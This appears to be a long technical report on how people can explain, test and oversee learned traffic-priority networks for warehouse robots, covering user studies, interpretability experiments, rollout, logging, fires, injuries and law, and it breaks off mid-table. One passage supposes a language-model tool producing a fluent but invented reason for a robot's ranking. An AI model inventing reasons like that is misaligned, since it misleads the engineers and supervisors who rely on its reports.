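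Leaving seemingly irrelevant robots out of an explanation works well when everyone knows that a rescue needs one flying robot and one ground robot. In warehouse traffic, any of a hundred robots might affect whether robot 12 goes first, so an engineer who left out the ones that seemed irrelevant could leave out the real cause.

The same team's *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023) added questions about the order of tasks. A user proposes another plan, and the software lists every reason it wouldn't work, while the older method used for comparison gives only the first reason.

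*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) extended the method to robots that each follow their own policy and observe only the cells around them. These robots have no shared clock, so the records may not show which of two tasks came first. The new summaries show only the order that the records establish. The answers use "must" for conditions that are certain and "may" for those that are not. In one example, task A must be complete before robots 2 and 4 can do task C, and task B may also need to be complete.

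Reporting uncertainty this way can make an answer useless. In the largest warehouse test, which had four robots and 19 tasks, the answer to a "when" question contained 153 uncertain features and no certain ones, so a supervisor could not learn from it which features must matter. An older method adapted for comparison gave 267 features and presented them all as certain, because it could not represent uncertainty about the order.

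These summaries also describe completed tasks rather than traffic. They could show that robot 12 delivered its pod before robot 30, but a supervisor investigating a jam needs to know which robot gave way in the aisle.

### What the user studies measured

Boggess, Kraus and Feng tested the 2022 method in one study of 116 people and the 2026 method in two studies, one of 20 people and one of 21. They recruited participants through university mailing lists, and each person tried both the new method and an alternative. The table gives the average scores they reported.

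| What people used | Participants | New method | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary chart or animation, 2022 | 116 | 1.8 of 2 correct | 0.9 of 2 correct |
| Filtered or unfiltered answers, 2022 | 116 | 5.2 of 6 correct | 2.3 of 6 correct |
| New summaries or separate charts for each robot, 2026 | 20 | 4.25 of 6 correct | 3.1 of 6 correct |

In the other 2026 study, people also scored higher with the new answers on all three types of question. That study used a search-and-rescue scenario with four robots and four tasks.

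Participants' opinions were less consistent than their scores. In both 2022 and 2026, they rated the new summaries as more complete, but Boggess and colleagues found no significant difference in ratings of the other six qualities, which included understanding, satisfaction and trust. Participants rated the new answers to questions higher on all seven qualities in both years.

The differences in scores are large, but they only compare one explanation with another, because none of these studies had a group that worked without explanations. Participants in 2022 also had to predict what a robot would do "based on the explanation", so they could get full marks by reading the explanation carefully even if it misdescribed the policy. The studies are therefore good evidence that people can understand these explanations, but little evidence that the explanations would help anyone catch a bad policy.

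*Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction* (2019) compared giving people explanations with giving them none. Participants played a computer game in which they steered among software agents that followed right-of-way rules. The explanations helped more when there were more rules to follow. This is encouraging for warehouses, which are complicated, but the explanations could be exact because the game's rules were written down, and nobody has such a list of rules for the priority network.

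### Plausible explanations that may be wrong

Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, treat fidelity, which they call veracity, as a basic requirement. They warn that invented reasons can mislead people and leave them worse off than no explanation would. The safest explanations come from the part of the software that made the decision, or from a log of what it did. If a separate model produces the explanations, someone has to check that it agrees with the software that made the decision.

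One test they suggest is to look for two situations in which the system behaves differently even though everything the explanation mentions is the same in both. Suppose the network ranks robot 12 first, and a tool attributes this to the crowd behind it. An engineer then finds a situation with the same crowd in which the network ranks robot 12 60th. The engineer now knows that the crowd can't be the whole reason, without having read any of the network's internal numbers.

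Winikoff and colleagues rated the 2022 answers from Boggess, Kraus and Feng as reliable because the software generates them directly from the policy's behaviour. They noted that the answers describe likely sequences of events, not a particular run. Their rating seems too high for investigating causes, because the answers depend on features that people chose, and a feature in an answer may only accompany the real cause, as in Rudin's COMPAS example.

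False confidence is therefore a real risk, though these studies don't measure it directly. People rated the new answers higher on whether they let people know how trustworthy the robots were, but the researchers didn't test whether they would notice a false explanation. A fair test for a warehouse would include some bad policies and some wrong explanations, and would count how often supervisors stopped the fleet when they should have and when they shouldn't have.

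### How many robots one person can supervise

Schneider and colleagues chose four robots and seven tasks because a pilot study showed that even this small number took people considerable effort. Participants had to examine each robot closely, which nobody could do for a whole warehouse fleet.

Researchers who study how people work with robots often estimate the limit with a measure called fan-out:

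robots per person = (time a robot can run unattended ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

If a robot can run for 10 minutes between interventions and each intervention takes 30 seconds, one person can handle 600 ÷ 30 + 1 = 21 robots. With the same 30-second interventions, one person could handle 1,000 robots only if each ran for about 8 hours and 20 minutes between interventions. The formula overestimates how many robots one person can handle, because it doesn't account for robots needing help at the same time, as dozens may in a jam.

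A person can direct many more robots by giving instructions to groups. In 2023, Julie Adams and colleagues reported that one commander completed missions with a swarm of 100 robots in a military field exercise, though the commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload. Directing a swarm is also easier than checking the reasons for each robot's movements.

Explanations are most useful for a few selected cases. Software could watch for robots that have stood still too long or aisles where throughput has dropped, then alert a supervisor to the robots involved. But the supervisor then depends on those alerts, and if a policy slowly gets worse everywhere without triggering one, nobody will ask for an explanation.

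### Amazon's Project Eluna

Project Eluna is an AI system that recommends actions in plain language to warehouse operators, who would otherwise have to watch dozens of dashboards. Amazon planned to pilot it at a fulfilment centre in Tennessee during the 2025 holiday season, starting with package sorting. In Amazon's example, an operator asks, "Where should we shift people to avoid a bottleneck?" and Eluna gives a recommendation based on current and past data from the building.

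In the system described in *Eluna* (Liu, Sreekar and colleagues, 2026), experts' written procedures become a graph of linked steps that check for a problem, look for its cause, or set out what to do about it. When a measurement crosses a limit, a language model retrieves only the part of the procedure that could apply. The model assigns the checks to smaller agents that can query live data, and uses their findings to choose the next step.

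In production, Eluna diagnoses problems with robotic conveyance and processes inventory tickets through a 46-step procedure. On tickets, its largest version agreed with human experts 94% of the time. For conveyance, Liu and colleagues tested it on 1,500 real scenarios and compared its findings with those of an ordinary program that followed the same procedure exactly. An operator can compare Eluna's diagnosis with the written steps, which makes it easier to check than a priority order from a neural network. But agreement with the procedure doesn't show that the procedure is right or that operators make better decisions with Eluna's help.

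Nothing published appears to show Eluna explaining a robot traffic decision, such as why one robot gave way to another. Amazon's announcement mentions Eluna and DeepFleet together as tools that support people, but it doesn't describe Eluna as a way to ask about DeepFleet's decisions.

If Amazon connected a system like Eluna to the planner's logs, the system could correctly report that robot 12 stopped because the planner had found no path for it. The logs would not record why a network had ranked robot 12 low, but a language model could still produce a fluent reason. An engineer would have to test that reason against the network's behaviour, or against evidence from inside the network, before relying on it.

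## What can be read from inside the network

Researchers learned what they know about the priority network by watching which robots it ranks first and by retraining it with parts removed. They could also study its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular situation. Unlike the learned multipliers, which stay fixed after training, these change whenever the robots move. The most informative activations are probably the 32 numbers in each robot's vector when the decoder starts choosing which robot goes first.

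### Three ways to look inside

A probe is a small model that researchers train to estimate a known quantity from a network's activations. Suppose each robot's vector had only two numbers, and researchers had recorded thousands of vectors along with how many other robots were within five cells. They might find that this formula works well:

crowding ≈ 3 × first number + 4 × second number

A robot with the vector (2, 1) would then have about 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10 robots near it. The researchers check the formula on vectors they didn't use to fit it. They keep the formula simple because a powerful probe could compute the answer itself from the raw information in the vector.

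Researchers must choose what a probe looks for, but they can train a sparse autoencoder without naming a quantity first. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a list of patterns, called features, and rebuilds each activation vector by adding up a few of them. The list usually has more features than the vector has numbers. Suppose the features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The vector (2, 2) could be two units of the first plus two of the second, but training favours two units of the third, because that takes one feature instead of two. Researchers then look at when each feature is active and try to name it.

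In activation patching, researchers run the network on two situations and copy an activation from one run into the other. Say the network ranks robot 12 near the top when the aisle behind it is full, and about 60th when the aisle is empty. The researchers repeat the full-aisle run but replace robot 12's vector with the one from the empty-aisle run. If robot 12 drops to about 60th, its vector carried the information that changed its rank. If it stays near the top, the network probably gets that information from somewhere else, such as the other robots' vectors. Researchers can also set an activation to zero or to its average (ablation), or push it in a chosen direction (steering).

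Only interventions on the network test whether it uses the information researchers find in it. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) distinguishes probes, which establish that a property is present, from causal claims, which concern whether the network uses it. For example, a robot's position is enough to calculate its distance from every station, so a good probe might recover all those distances from a network whose decisions depend on none of them.

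Results from a single kind of intervention can also mislead. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning, uses six different interventions because an effect seen with only one may come from the side effects of how it corrupts the activations.

### Distances and shapes in route-planning networks

The most similar well-studied systems are networks that plan delivery routes. In the standard test, the travelling salesman problem, the network receives the coordinates of a set of stops and must find the shortest tour that visits each one and returns to the start. It picks one stop at a time, much as the priority network's decoder picks one robot at a time.

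Most of the research concerns three networks called AM, POMO and LEHD. AM and POMO do most of their computation once, before the first pick, while LEHD repeats most of it before every pick. The priority network is built more like AM and POMO, so results for those two are probably the better guide to it.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained probes on all three in *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models*. One probe estimated the distance from the current stop to each unvisited stop. A score of 1 means its estimates were perfect, and 0 means they were no better than always guessing the average. Another probe had to tell the stop that comes next in the best tour from the one that is merely nearest. For that probe, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers ran each probe twice, the second time also giving it products of pairs of numbers from the vectors.

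| Vectors probed | Distance | Distance, with products | Best or nearest stop | Best or nearest, with products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM, before any attention | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| AM, after processing | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| POMO, after processing | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| LEHD, after processing | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

A probe can score well even when the network has computed little. The unprocessed vectors in the first row hold little more than the stops' coordinates, so most of their 0.71 score comes from the probe's own arithmetic. POMO's score is only slightly higher, at 0.79. The second task is better evidence that the networks had computed something, because the unprocessed vectors stayed near chance in both versions.

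Zhang and colleagues also tested whether LEHD itself uses the entries their probes relied on most heavily, a few of the 128 in each vector. LEHD's tours of 100 stops are normally 0.57% longer than the best possible. Setting entries 31 and 97 to zero raised that excess to 60.43%, while setting two other prominent entries to zero raised it only to 0.62%. Keeping entries 31 and 97 and discarding the other 126 gave an excess of 0.65%.

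The result is striking, but these vectors come from the last layer, immediately before LEHD scores the stops. The test therefore shows more about where the network encodes its preference than about how it computes it. Entry 31 can also be replaced, since keeping entries 32 and 97 instead gave 0.75%.

Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, used a sparse autoencoder, so they didn't have to choose the quantities in advance. They trained a route planner similar to AM on 100 evenly scattered stops, and its tours were within about 1% of the best. They collected its activation vectors from 100,000 problems. The autoencoder had four times as many features as each vector had numbers, and at most a tenth of the features could be active for any one stop.

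To interpret a feature, the researchers drew ten problems on one map and coloured each stop by how active the feature was there. Some features were active for stops on the outer boundary, some for stops in dense clusters, and some along lines that divided the map in two. People who plan routes by hand use similar ideas, but nobody had programmed these ideas into the network.

Narad and colleagues call their analysis "primarily correlational". They did not switch a feature off to see whether the network chose a different stop. They also picked the autoencoder's settings partly by how interpretable the features looked, and they give examples instead of a count of the features that had a clear meaning. For a warehouse, the method would be a good way to get ideas for tests.

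### Planning a few stops ahead

In *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) asked whether these networks plan beyond the next stop. They call earlier work purely correlational. That is unfair to Zhang and colleagues, who ran ablations, but the 2026 paper's causal tests go much further.

Researchers first trained probes to predict which stops a network would choose later. On tours of 100 stops, a probe on LEHD's second-to-last layer identified the stop two picks ahead 86% of the time, three ahead 58% and four ahead 33%. Part of this accuracy could come from LEHD often choosing the nearest stop. When the researchers kept only cases in which its next choice was not the nearest stop, the figures for two and three picks ahead fell to 68% and 39%, still far above chance. For AM and POMO, accuracy dropped sharply after the first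 pick.

The researchers then tested whether LEHD uses this information. They worked out the route LEHD would have followed if it had taken its second choice for the next stop. They steered the vectors of stops two to five picks along that route, without changing the vectors of either candidate for the next stop. This shifted LEHD's preference towards its second choice. Steering the same vectors in random directions, or steering stops much further along, had little effect.

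The researchers got a similar result by moving the later stops on the alternative route closer together on the map instead of changing the activations. The agreement between the two tests makes the finding fairly convincing. However, the researchers measured the change in preference, not how often LEHD switched to the other stop.

Askari and colleagues found a different role for the starting point through patching, in which they replaced its vector with that of a stop the tour had already visited. When the replacement lay in nearly the opposite direction from the current stop, LEHD tended to visit the remaining stops in reverse order. On a scale from 0 to 1, the new order had a similarity of 0.39 to the original order and 0.54 to its reverse. POMO kept almost the same order, with a similarity of 0.96 to the original.

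POMO followed a much more rigid pattern. It moved clockwise around the map while zigzagging between the edge and the middle, and AM did something similar anticlockwise. The researchers found this by studying finished tours, without looking inside the network. The pattern suited the evenly scattered stops used in training, but on 500 clustered stops POMO's tours were 43.5% longer than the best. Retraining on clustered stops cut this to 24.7%. The priority network was also trained on evenly spread demand, which is a reason to check it for similar patterns before using it in a building with a few very busy aisles.

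### What a more interpretable decoder costs

In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) measured the drawbacks of a more interpretable design. The networks planned routes to 50 customers under limits on load, delivery times and distance. With the first type of decoder, software removes every customer whose visit would break a limit before the network chooses. With the second, the software removes only customers already visited on the route, and the network has to learn the limits from penalties in training.

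The difference matters when a dispatcher asks why a vehicle didn't go to customer 8. If customer 8 would have broken a limit, the first type of network never learned to score that option, so the only explanation is that the software removed it. With the second type, a program can search for a small change that would have made customer 8 possible, such as a delivery window that closes ten minutes later. Afifi's search found such changes at 3% to 6% of steps with the second type and at none with the first. Letting the first type choose from more options after training didn't help, so the difference comes from what the networks learned.

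The table shows how much longer the routes were than the best known, averaged over 16 kinds of problem.

| Design of the rest of the network | Software enforces limits | Network learns limits | Cost in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.82% | 2.87% | 1.05 |
| Graph-based | 1.54% | 2.91% | 1.37 |
| Graph-based, with specialist parts | 1.39% | 2.78% | 1.39 |

Afifi rounds this to about one point. The loss is small, but so is the benefit, since the new kind of answer is available at no more than 6% of steps. The second decoder also receives extra inputs, such as the vehicle's remaining capacity, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning the limits.

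The explanations were not very stable. Afifi trained four copies of each network from different random starting points and compared which customer most influenced a decision in each copy. Pairs of copies agreed only about half the time, with either decoder. Different explanation methods also disagreed about the same network. For the attention design, one method attributed about 60% of the influence to load limits, while another attributed the largest share to delivery times. Removing the inputs that each method ranked highest changed decisions about equally often, so that test couldn't show which explanation was right.

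Afifi leaves tests with dispatchers to future work. This design is unsuitable for preventing collisions in a warehouse because it gives up the guarantee that a planner or shield provides.

### A network that plans how to push boxes

The most detailed account of learned planning comes from studies of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network has about 1.3 million adjustable numbers and learned to play through reinforcement learning, without a model of the game's rules.

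In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes changed as the network spent longer processing the position. When one route was blocked, a longer one could replace it before the player moved.

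*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) compared how well probes predicted the future with how often editing the activations along a probe's direction changed the player's moves as intended.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score out of 100 | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direction each box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
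| Direction the player will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The second row is the clearest example of why prediction isn't enough. The probe read the next box from the activations fairly well, but editing what it read hardly ever changed what the player did. The network may use the information anyway, because the researchers edited one square at a time and activations for the other squares could still contain the old plan.

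Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later read the plan without a probe (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025). The network stores 96 grids of numbers, each matching the board square by square. In some grids, a high number on a square means a box there will move right. Other grids show the other directions or the player's moves in the same way.

The researchers also worked out how the network builds a plan. In a simplified case, a box is on square 3 of a row and its target is on square 7. High "right" values appear on square 3 and on square 6, next to the target. Each round of computation extends these values forwards from square 3 and backwards from square 6, until squares 3 to 6 form a route. An obstacle produces negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. If there are two possible routes for the same box, the one with higher values suppresses the other.

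Experiments that altered the network support this account. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 grids that hold paths cut the number of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Editing the grids for box and player movement redirected the player 88.1% of the time. When the researchers strengthened the connections that extend routes by a factor of 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 puzzle, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starts. In the original network, 21 of the 96 grids still have no clear meaning.

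Overseers may not be able to infer what a network represents internally from its reward formula. Training penalized the player 0.1 for every step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no such penalty in the stored paths. The network favors shorter routes mainly because they connect first. Researchers might likewise find nothing inside the priority network that matches the heavy penalty for stalled robots in its reward.

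### A proposed test for a warehouse network

Nobody seems to have published a study of this kind on a warehouse fleet policy. Poupart and colleagues suggest ways to use these methods on teams of robots, such as grouping robots with similar roles or steering a swarm's behaviour, but these are research ideas, not results. The test described next is also a proposal, and would check whether the priority network really favours robots in crowded places.

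Researchers would first record each robot's 32-number vector and count the other robots within five cells of that robot. One simulated run with 100 robots and 160 planning rounds gives 16,000 examples, plenty for a linear probe with 33 adjustable numbers. They could also try a count of future conflicts. *STEAM* (2026) describes how to calculate one by following every robot's shortest path forwards and marking where two robots would get in each other's way.

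The network's input already contains every robot's path, so researchers should run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network to see how well it can detect crowding without any learning by the network. They should also check whether the probe can detect when a cell is more crowded than usual for that cell. If it can't, the vector may only encode that the robot is in a place where jams often form.

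Next, the researchers would change the crowding reading and see whether the robot's rank changes. In the two-number example, adding (0.6, 0.8) to the vector (2, 1) gives (2.6, 1.8), which raises the reading from 10 robots to 15. Because the decoder picks robots partly at random, they would compare average ranks over perhaps 1,000 orders, which the network can generate in a fraction of a second. If robot 12 moved from about 50th to 20th, and random edits of the same size left it near 50th, the network would be using something the probe reads.

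The researchers could check this separately with patching. They could put robot 12 in cell 413 twice with the same goal, once with a crowd around it and once without, and swap its vectors between the two runs. The cell and path would be the same, so only the other traffic could explain a change in rank.

If the probe worked but no edit changed the ranking, "crowded robots go first" would still describe where the high-priority robots tend to be, but engineers would have little reason to think crowding caused the ranking. If the edits did change the ranking, engineers would have a reason to try replacing the network with a written rule based on crowding.

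### Why a fleet is harder than a single route

Researchers can calculate the best tour of 100 stops, so they can label the right next stop and train a probe to find it in the network. They can't train an equivalent probe for a warehouse fleet, because nobody can calculate the best priority order for 100 robots over a long run.

Sokoban is also easier because its network stores numbers square by square, so researchers could lay them over the board and see a route. The priority network's decoder works from one vector per robot, and information about a jam may be spread over the vectors of thirty robots. Changing one vector might do nothing because the other 29 still carry the information. Testing every pair of vectors in a fleet of 100 would take 4,950 experiments for a single moment, and testing larger groups would take far more.

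A change in rank may also have no effect on the floor, because the planner can still give the robots the same paths. If the paths do change, the robots end up in different places, which changes the network's next input. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the point that, in groups of language-model agents, a test that changes one output without replaying what follows can miss the effect on the whole system. For a warehouse, researchers would have to keep the simulation running after each edit, probably for hundreds of steps, and repeat it many times to average out the random draws.

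The results may not hold for a new network, either. Zheng and colleagues trained a separate network for each layout and fleet size, and a company might retrain its own every few months. Engineers could refit the crowding probe in minutes, but they would also have to repeat the edits, because a new network could contain the same information without using it.

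## What results, incidents and law let overseers catch

A company that retrains its network every few months can put each new version through the same tests without looking inside it. It can run the version in simulation, introduce it in stages, log what the robots do, and switch to a simpler policy if traffic gets worse. These methods reveal problems only under conditions somebody thought to test and in results somebody chose to measure.

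### Altered floors and different loads

Tests in simulation can cover layouts that a policy was not trained on. Zheng and colleagues trained a priority network for 120 robots on a Symbotic-style layout, then ran it without retraining on four rearranged maps. The network beat random priority orders by more on some maps than on others.

| Change to the map | Effect on traffic | Network's lead over random orders |
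|---|---|---|
| Longer aisles | Queues at choke points | Larger |
| Shorter aisles | More competition for the cross-aisles | Smaller |
| Inbound and outbound stations swapped | Main flow reversed | Smaller |
| Inbound and outbound stations alternating along the edge | Constant opposing streams around the edge | Larger |

The case with swapped stations is probably the most informative, because a network that had only memorised where traffic builds up would have performed poorly once the main flow reversed.

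All four maps have the same width and height as the original, since the network's cell vectors fit only maps of that size. Suppose the software numbers cells row by row on a map 40 cells wide, so that cell 413 is the 13th cell in row 11. If the company extends the building by one column, cell 413 becomes the third cell in that row, but the network still uses the vector it learned for the 13th. The tests therefore don't show how the network would perform in a larger building, and the company would have to train a new network for one.

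The tests didn't include skewed demand or other ordinary problems, such as robots breaking down or aisles closing during a run. Moving the aisles may also have opened cells that were shelves during training. The network would have learned nothing useful about those cells, but the published results don't separate them from the rest.

Zheng and colleagues also varied the load. Networks trained for 120 robots did about as well with other fleet sizes as networks trained for those sizes. On the Amazon-style layout, total throughput under random orders eventually fell as the researchers added robots, while throughput under the network kept rising. The network also kept working when the planner looked more or fewer than 20 steps ahead. These results are somewhat reassuring for overseers, since a company will often add or remove a few robots without retraining.

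Most of these figures are averages over 16 runs, and averages can hide bad runs. On the Symbotic-style layout, fleets of 80 robots finished 18.4 ± 0.5 jobs per robot, while fleets of 120 finished 11.3 ± 2.2. The reported spread grew from about 3% of the average to about 20%, so some of the 120-robot runs must have gone much worse than others.

Sixteen runs are also too few to reveal a rare jam. If one run in 20 ends in a serious jam, there is a 44% chance that 16 runs include none. It takes about 300 consecutive runs without a jam to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs jam. The runs may also be too short. If a time step lasts a second, 800 steps cover about 13 minutes, so a jam that takes an hour to build up would never appear.

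### Introducing a policy in stages

Nobody appears to have published a staged trial of a learned routing policy on a working floor, but ordinary engineering practice suggests the steps. The first is a shadow run, in which the network ranks the real robots while the old policy still controls them. Engineers can check that the network is fast enough at the busiest hour and that it copes with missing or late data. They learn little about throughput, because they can't observe which jams the network would have caused or prevented if it had been in control.

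The network could then control the fleet on some shifts, chosen at random, and the old policy on the others. Suppose throughput normally varies by about 5% from shift to shift and the company hopes for a gain of 3%. A standard calculation shows that it would need about 44 shifts under each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. At two shifts a day, the trial would last a month and a half. Each shift should start with a clear floor, so that a jam left over from one policy doesn't reduce the throughput measured for the other.

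A trial of that length can determine whether the network is worth using, but the company would need to keep watching for rarer faults afterwards.

### Logs and alarms

For the priority network, a useful log would contain every robot's position and goals, the five candidate orders and their scores, the chosen plan, the waits that the repair step added, and the network's version. It would also need the random seeds, because without them a replay would produce different orders. Storage is no obstacle. If a step lasts a second, a fleet of 100 robots replans 17,280 times a day, and a day's candidate orders take up less than 10 megabytes.

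With such a log, an engineer could restart a simulation from ten minutes before a jam and run it 100 times under the network and 100 times under the old policy. If the jam formed in 70 of the runs under the network and 20 of those under the old policy, the engineer could conclude that the network probably contributed to it, without knowing why it ranked any robot where it did. The method depends on the accuracy of the simulator, which may not reproduce the jam at all.

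Fleet-wide throughput is a poor alarm because one robot stuck for an hour in a fleet of 100 lowers it by about 1%, which nobody would notice. The age of the oldest unfinished job would reveal that robot within minutes, and a count of stalled robots in each aisle would show a jam while it was still small. But more alarms produce more false ones. If software checks 50 aisles every minute and each check has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, supervisors get 72 false alarms a day and will soon ignore them. Waiting until a problem has lasted several minutes would remove many of these but would also slow the response.

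### Choosing a fallback

Switching off the priority network is technically easy, because the same planner can rank robots at random or put the one with the longest path first. But random rankings let jams form in simulation, so a supervisor who switched to them during a jam could make it worse.

A better fallback would also take robots off the floor. On the Symbotic-style layout, 120 robots under random orders finished about a quarter fewer jobs than 80 robots did. Once the extra robots had left the floor, a supervisor who switched policies and parked 40 robots would therefore lose far less throughput than one who only switched policies. Staff would need to practise this before the December rush.

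The simplest fallback is to stop every robot. Li and colleagues built this into their model of a warehouse with human workers, which they used to test the CARVS dispatcher. If the planner can't finish in time, all the robots stay where they are for that step while the workers carry on. Finding a group of robots that could safely keep moving would mean solving many more planning problems, with no sign of which robots caused the failure. Stopping every robot is safe in their model, but two badly placed robots can delay the whole fleet.

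### The fire at Erith

On 16 July 2021, a fire broke out at a warehouse in Erith, south-east London, where the online grocer Ocado runs robots on a grid above stacks of storage boxes. Ocado attributed the fire to a collision between three robots (Bateman, 2021, *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders*). The fire brigade sent 15 engines and about 100 firefighters. According to The Grocer, about 800 staff had left the building by the time crews arrived, and Ocado cancelled thousands of orders or moved them to other sites. Nobody was hurt. Ocado told Retail Insight Network that the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid.

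The cause is less certain than the headlines suggest. Eleven days later, Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado’s Erith CFC* (2021) reported that the London Fire Brigade still considered the cause unclear. None of these accounts explains why the robots were on a collision course, how the collision started a fire, or what Ocado changed afterwards.

It is also unknown whether a learned policy was involved. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 126* lists the fire as harm from an alleged AI system, but this label doesn't identify the software directing the robots. A worn wheel, a lost radio signal or a mistake in hand-written code could also have caused the fire.

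The public record is better for an earlier fire at Ocado's warehouse in Andover, in February 2019. BBC News' *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault* reports that investigators traced it to an electrical fault in a battery-charging unit, which set fire to a robot's plastic lid. Ocado then removed the lids and added heat sensors and more smoke detectors. Even a thorough study of the traffic software would not have found that fault. Heat and smoke sensors work whatever the cause of a fire, which is a strong argument for having them around any fleet.

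It appears that no later public account attributes a warehouse collision or stoppage to a learned policy. This is weak evidence that such policies are safe, because companies have little reason to announce a jam they cleared themselves, and outsiders often don't know which software a fleet uses.

### Injuries in robotic warehouses

Injuries are the result that matters most, and the best evidence on them comes from Amazon. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) found 40% fewer severe injuries in robotic warehouses than in traditional ones, but 77% more non-severe injuries. Severe injuries, such as broken bones, kept people off work, while non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often led to lighter duties. An earlier version of the study covered more than 140 Amazon warehouses in the United States from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's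 *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

The total rises if a traditional warehouse has more than about 52 non-severe injuries for every 100 severe ones. For example, with invented numbers, if it has 4 severe and 2 non-severe injuries per 100 workers, applying the two percentages gives 2.4 and 3.5, so the total hardly changes. If it has 3 of each, the result is 1.8 and 5.3, and the total rises from 6 to 7.1.

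The researchers attribute at least part of the increase to a faster pace of work. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that the increase was especially sharp during busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays, which fits that explanation. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Workers in robotic buildings found the work less exhausting, but some had to pick two or three times as fast as those elsewhere.

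Amazon chose which buildings got robots, so the comparison isn't an experiment. Whether an injury counts as severe also depends partly on management. If a warehouse offers light duties to someone with a bad back, the injury may count as non-severe instead of severe, without anybody being safer.

Other figures seem to conflict with these. OnLabor reported a union coalition's calculation that Amazon's robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, a rate more than 54% higher than at its other sites. Amazon told GeekWire that in 2022 recordable injuries were 15% lower at robotic sites and lost-time injuries were 18% lower. Some of the gap arises because the coalition counted people on light duties as seriously injured. The years also differ, and neither comparison adjusts for differences between the buildings, so the study by Burtch and colleagues deserves more weight than either.

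None of these studies separates the effects of the traffic software from those of the robots, the workstations or the targets managers set, so they can't show whether a learned policy injures more people than a written one.

Amazon's injury figures show how much the choice of baseline can matter. The company has publicised a fall of about 30% in its injury rate between 2019 and 2023. In *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), staff of the US Senate HELP Committee accepted that the rate had fallen but pointed out that 2019 was an unusually bad year, with a rate 24% above that of 2017. The rate was 9.01 per 100 workers in 2019 and 6.54 in 2023. Measured from 2017, the fall is only about 10%. An overseer who judges a fleet by its results should choose the baseline before the results come in.

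### How a fleet sets the pace

A fleet policy can speed up a person's work even though nothing in its reward concerns people. Suppose robots bring 180 pods an hour to a station, and the picker takes an average of 1.2 items from each, or 216 items an hour. If each item takes 12 seconds, the picker works for about 43 minutes and rests for 17 while waiting for pods. A new policy then delivers 25% more pods. The picker now handles 270 items an hour, works for 54 minutes and rests for only 6, although no manager has raised a target.

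A policy that kept every worker busy without a pause would score very well in training, because a reward like GRAND's counts finished jobs. In the model that Li and colleagues used, the objective is the number of finished tasks, and workers appear only as a reason for robots to stand still. The software gets one signal per robot, which shows whether the robot is waiting for or working with a person.

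Managers can then turn the faster flow into a requirement. Workers in traditional Amazon warehouses had to scan about 100 items an hour, while those in robotic ones had to scan as many as 400, according to Carrier Management (2020). Workers at robotic sites told the Senate staff they were expected to make up to 450 picks an hour. Some had a timer on their screen that restarted with each scan, and one had to average seven seconds between scans. Amazon supplied only 285 documents, so the staff relied heavily on workers who had come forward. Their accounts are better treated as examples than as averages.

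In one internal study of the link between pace and injury, Project Elderwand, Amazon looked at people picking from robotic shelves and put the upper limit at 1,940 repetitions in a ten-hour shift. The Star's *Amazon disregarded internal warnings on injuries, US Senate investigation claims* (2024) gives this as about 216 items an hour, which matches nine hours of picking and an hour of breaks. Pickers typically handled more than 266 an hour.

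The study recommended that software impose breaks based on each person's rate, according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. Amazon replied that it had piloted forced breaks to see whether they reduced the pace of work and affected strain injuries, and that they were ineffective. This is a reason to doubt the remedy, but it doesn't refute the limit, because if the breaks failed to slow people down, the pilot couldn't show how slower work would have affected injuries.

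A company could also control the pace with a rule outside the network. In the example above, releasing a pod to a station at most once every 20 seconds would hold the picker to about 216 items an hour, however good the fleet became. Anyone could read this rule, and an inspector could check it against the log. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a limit reduces injuries.

### Which laws reach a fleet policy

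Few rules mention fleet coordination, so most apply to it only when it affects safety or workers. The table shows the rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | Does it reach a coordination policy? | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Mainly if the policy affects safety | Safety assessment, some records, limited information for operators | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, safety components in machinery | Probably not, if a checked planner prevents collisions | Tests, logs and human oversight, through the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
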